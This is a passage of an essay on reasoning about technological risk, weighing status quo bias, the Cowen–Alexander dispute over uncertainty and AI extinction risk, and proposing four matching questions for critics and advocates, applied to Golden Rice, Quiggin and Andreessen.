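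Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* appeals to a longer record of failed prophecies. In 1963, the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the century, because of nuclear war. That gave survival a 25% chance, so humanity's survival is evidence that he was too pessimistic. But it is little help in judging whether another critic is right to see a 5% risk in a different technology.

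Koopman and Frazier's stronger objection is that nobody proposed a workable system of regulation that the pause would have allowed time to set up. The claim is sweeping, but if true, it is a good reason to doubt that a pause would have achieved much. The objection would apply equally to a risk critic with no status quo bias.

Critics can wrongly assume that society will stay as it is if a technology stops. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, another forum post, is named after this mistake and credits the writer Lewis Anslow with identifying it. For example, delaying nuclear power led people to burn more coal. Similarly, if development of new AI systems stopped, people could still use existing ones to spread false information and automate jobs, but would have less of the extra wealth that might pay to help those who lost work.

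This is a real gap in any argument that treats a pause as a return to safety. But a critic can close it by comparing what would happen during the pause with what would happen otherwise. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* itself concedes that the dangers of stopping may turn out smaller than those of going on.

The comparison with hunter-gatherers in *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* is meant to show that the loss of the human species wouldn't be the end of everything valuable, because digital minds could have good lives too. It doesn't show that people who fear AI are mistaken about what will happen, since the post accepts that farming destroyed many hunter-gatherer cultures, often through war and slavery. The post expresses hope that people and AI systems will live together in peace. But a hunter-gatherer who didn't want strangers to kill her children was hardly showing an unjustified preference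 for the status quo, and the same is true of people today.

The post is more persuasive about what would be lost by making an exception for AI. If AI comes to produce most economic growth, pausing it could hold back many other inventions, as pausing electricity in 1880 would have done. A critic who says she opposes only one technology should count those losses too.

### Cowen and Alexander on uncertainty

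The economist Tyler Cowen, in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), started from the same premise as the argument for precaution, that nobody can know what a radically new technology will do. No one foresaw the results of the printing press or fossil fuels when people first used them. Cowen recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI, which treats every specific scenario as unlikely, including AI destroying humanity. He concluded that "we should take the plunge".

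The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* ("MR" is Cowen's blog, *Marginal Revolution*). He describes the fallacy as reasoning that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would have any idea what was going to happen, but it would be absurd to conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

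Alexander looked for a better version of Cowen's argument and considered three:

- **Past cases.** No major invention has killed everyone, so the next one probably won't. Alexander answers that people could choose a different comparison. Each time a more intelligent human species appeared, he says, it wiped out the one before. He doesn't claim that this comparison is the right one, only that choosing between them takes an argument.
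- **Counting outcomes.** If extinction is one of a hundred possible outcomes, its probability is 1%. But people can make the list as long as they like by inventing more outcomes, and the outcomes needn't be equally likely.
- **Lack of proof.** If nobody has proved a danger, its probability is zero. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, Alexander says, doctors announced that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people when nobody had yet studied the question.

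These replies are good, but they don't address all of Cowen's argument, which didn't rest on uncertainty alone. He thought a long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending anyway, so "ongoing stasis" was not an option. He also thought AI could bring immense benefits and help people deal with other dangers to humanity. He argued that China might take the lead if the United States waited, and he saw no prospect of an international agreement. He also supported research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and had funded some of it himself.

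Cowen's point about stasis is a fair warning to anyone who assumes people can simply keep the present state. But it doesn't show that they should leave that state as quickly as possible, or by this route. Even if they can't stay, they still have good reason to examine an alternative before they commit to it.

Alexander is right that the risk of extinction can be large even when every scenario is unlikely. Suppose there are 200 equally likely scenarios, each with a probability of 0.5%. If 40 of them end in human extinction, the risk of extinction is 20%. To conclude that the risk is small, Cowen would need a reason to think that very few scenarios end that way. He also says the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, which is hard to reconcile with his agnosticism.

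Cowen also makes a charge of bias. He thinks people who keep arguing about the future talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to describe than the many ways in which a society holds together. This is plausible, and it resembles Bostrom and Ord's suspicion about how people picture enhancement. But it only describes how someone's thinking might have gone wrong. To show that it did, Cowen would have to point to good outcomes or safeguards that a particular argument left out.

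Alexander's own position has weaknesses. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, but his own objection to counting outcomes applies to this rule. If someone knows nothing about a ball's colour, the rule gives a 50% probability that it is red, 50% that it is blue and 50% that it is green, which can't all be right. Alexander also puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33%, but in his reply to Cowen he supports the figure only by saying that he has thought about the question a lot. He doesn't need the figure to expose the fallacy, but the post gives too little support for it to be treated as an established estimate.

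In a podcast he announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen argued that people who fear AI need to make a more convincing case. He also thought they were too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state over an uncertain danger. Both criticisms are reasonable. Alexander likewise demanded that Cowen give a probability or a specific argument instead of calling the danger a "distant possibility".

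The reasoning Alexander attacks has the same fault as the five-step argument for precaution. Both start from the claim that nobody can know what will happen. The first concludes that things will be fine and the second that everybody should assume the worst, but ignorance supports neither conclusion. People are also seldom equally ignorant about everything. A comment in the discussion of *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* gives the example of nuclear power, where engineers can tell that a certain reactor design might melt down even if the technology's long-term effects are unpredictable.

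### Four questions for critics and advocates

Four questions can help people find a gap in a critic's argument without guessing at her motives. An advocate of the technology should answer matching questions.

| | For a critic | For an advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | How would the harm come about? | How would the benefit come about, and what would prevent the harm? |
| The other option | Have you counted the harm of doing without the technology? | Have you counted the harm of going ahead? |
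| Evidence | What would convince you that it is safe enough? | What would convince you that it is too dangerous? |
| Consistency | Would you restrict an existing technology with the same risks and benefits? | Would you allow an existing technology with the same risks and benefits? |

The question about consistency, whether the critic would restrict the old technology too, tests most directly for status quo bias. If she would, she isn't favouring the old technology because it already exists. A critic who can't explain how the harm would happen, ignores benefits or rejects all evidence may instead be careless or far too cautious about everything. Unlike the reversal test, the consistency question works for a technology that has no opposite. But the comparison is fair only if both technologies are equally well understood, since a long safety record is a good reason to trust the older one more.

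The charge would be fair, for example, against a critic who said that no country should allow Golden Rice because its effects on nature are unknown.

She hasn't named a mechanism. If she added that the rice's genes might spread to wild rice, she would have to say what damage a wild plant could do by making beta-carotene. She also hasn't counted the harm of doing without the rice. On Chip J's lower figure, 250,000 children a year go blind from a lack of vitamin A. If the rice prevented only 1% of those cases, 2,500 more children would go blind for each year of delay.

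Next, she has to say what evidence would satisfy her. Chip J says independent tests have repeatedly found the rice safe over two decades. If no result could change her mind, she isn't really asking for evidence. Quiggin, by contrast, approves of the early precautions that followed the Asilomar conference and accepts that the research they allowed showed fairly convincingly that food from genetically modified crops is as safe as other food.

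Farmers already grow many varieties that breeders produced with radiation. If a critic of a new plant accepts those varieties, even though their effects on nature are no better known, she is holding the new plant to a stricter standard.

The charge is therefore fair as a criticism of her argument, but it doesn't establish her motive. She may care mostly about the power of seed companies, which Quiggin says is still controversial, and in that case she should argue about seed companies. The charge also doesn't prove that countries should grow the rice, because vitamin capsules might prevent more blindness for the same money. It applies only to opponents who argue this way, and we can't tell from Chip J's essay how many do, because he doesn't set out any opponent's argument in detail.

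It would be unfair to bring the same charge against Quiggin for wanting to slow AI. He describes how criminals use AI to copy people's voices for fraud, but not how AI could cause human extinction. He isn't convinced by the extinction scenarios he has read, and says only that he hasn't seen a clearly convincing argument that extinction can't happen or matters less than the risks AI might reduce. That is a weak reason for caution, because few people could prove this about any powerful technology.

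His other answers are good, and none of them suggests that he prefers things because they already exist. He considers the harm of doing without AI, including losing the chance that it would create enough prosperity to make nuclear war less likely. His view of modified crops shows that evidence of safety can satisfy him. He also thinks the world needs to stop burning coal, so he is willing to give up an existing technology because of its dangers. Someone who disagrees with him should ask for a credible account of how AI could cause extinction, rather than accuse him of status quo bias.

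Andreessen's manifesto does worse on some of the matching questions. He describes several ways AI could save lives, but his case that it will stay under control is little more than the belief that people will always be the masters of technology. He treats "existential risk" as a label for a campaign of demoralisation and doesn't estimate the harm that going ahead might cause. Nor does he say what evidence would make him want to slow down. He does have a reasonable answer on consistency, since he is just as keen to build nuclear fission plants, which use a decades-old technology with well-known dangers. His argument has serious gaps, but it would be unfair to explain them by saying that he likes AI merely because it is new.
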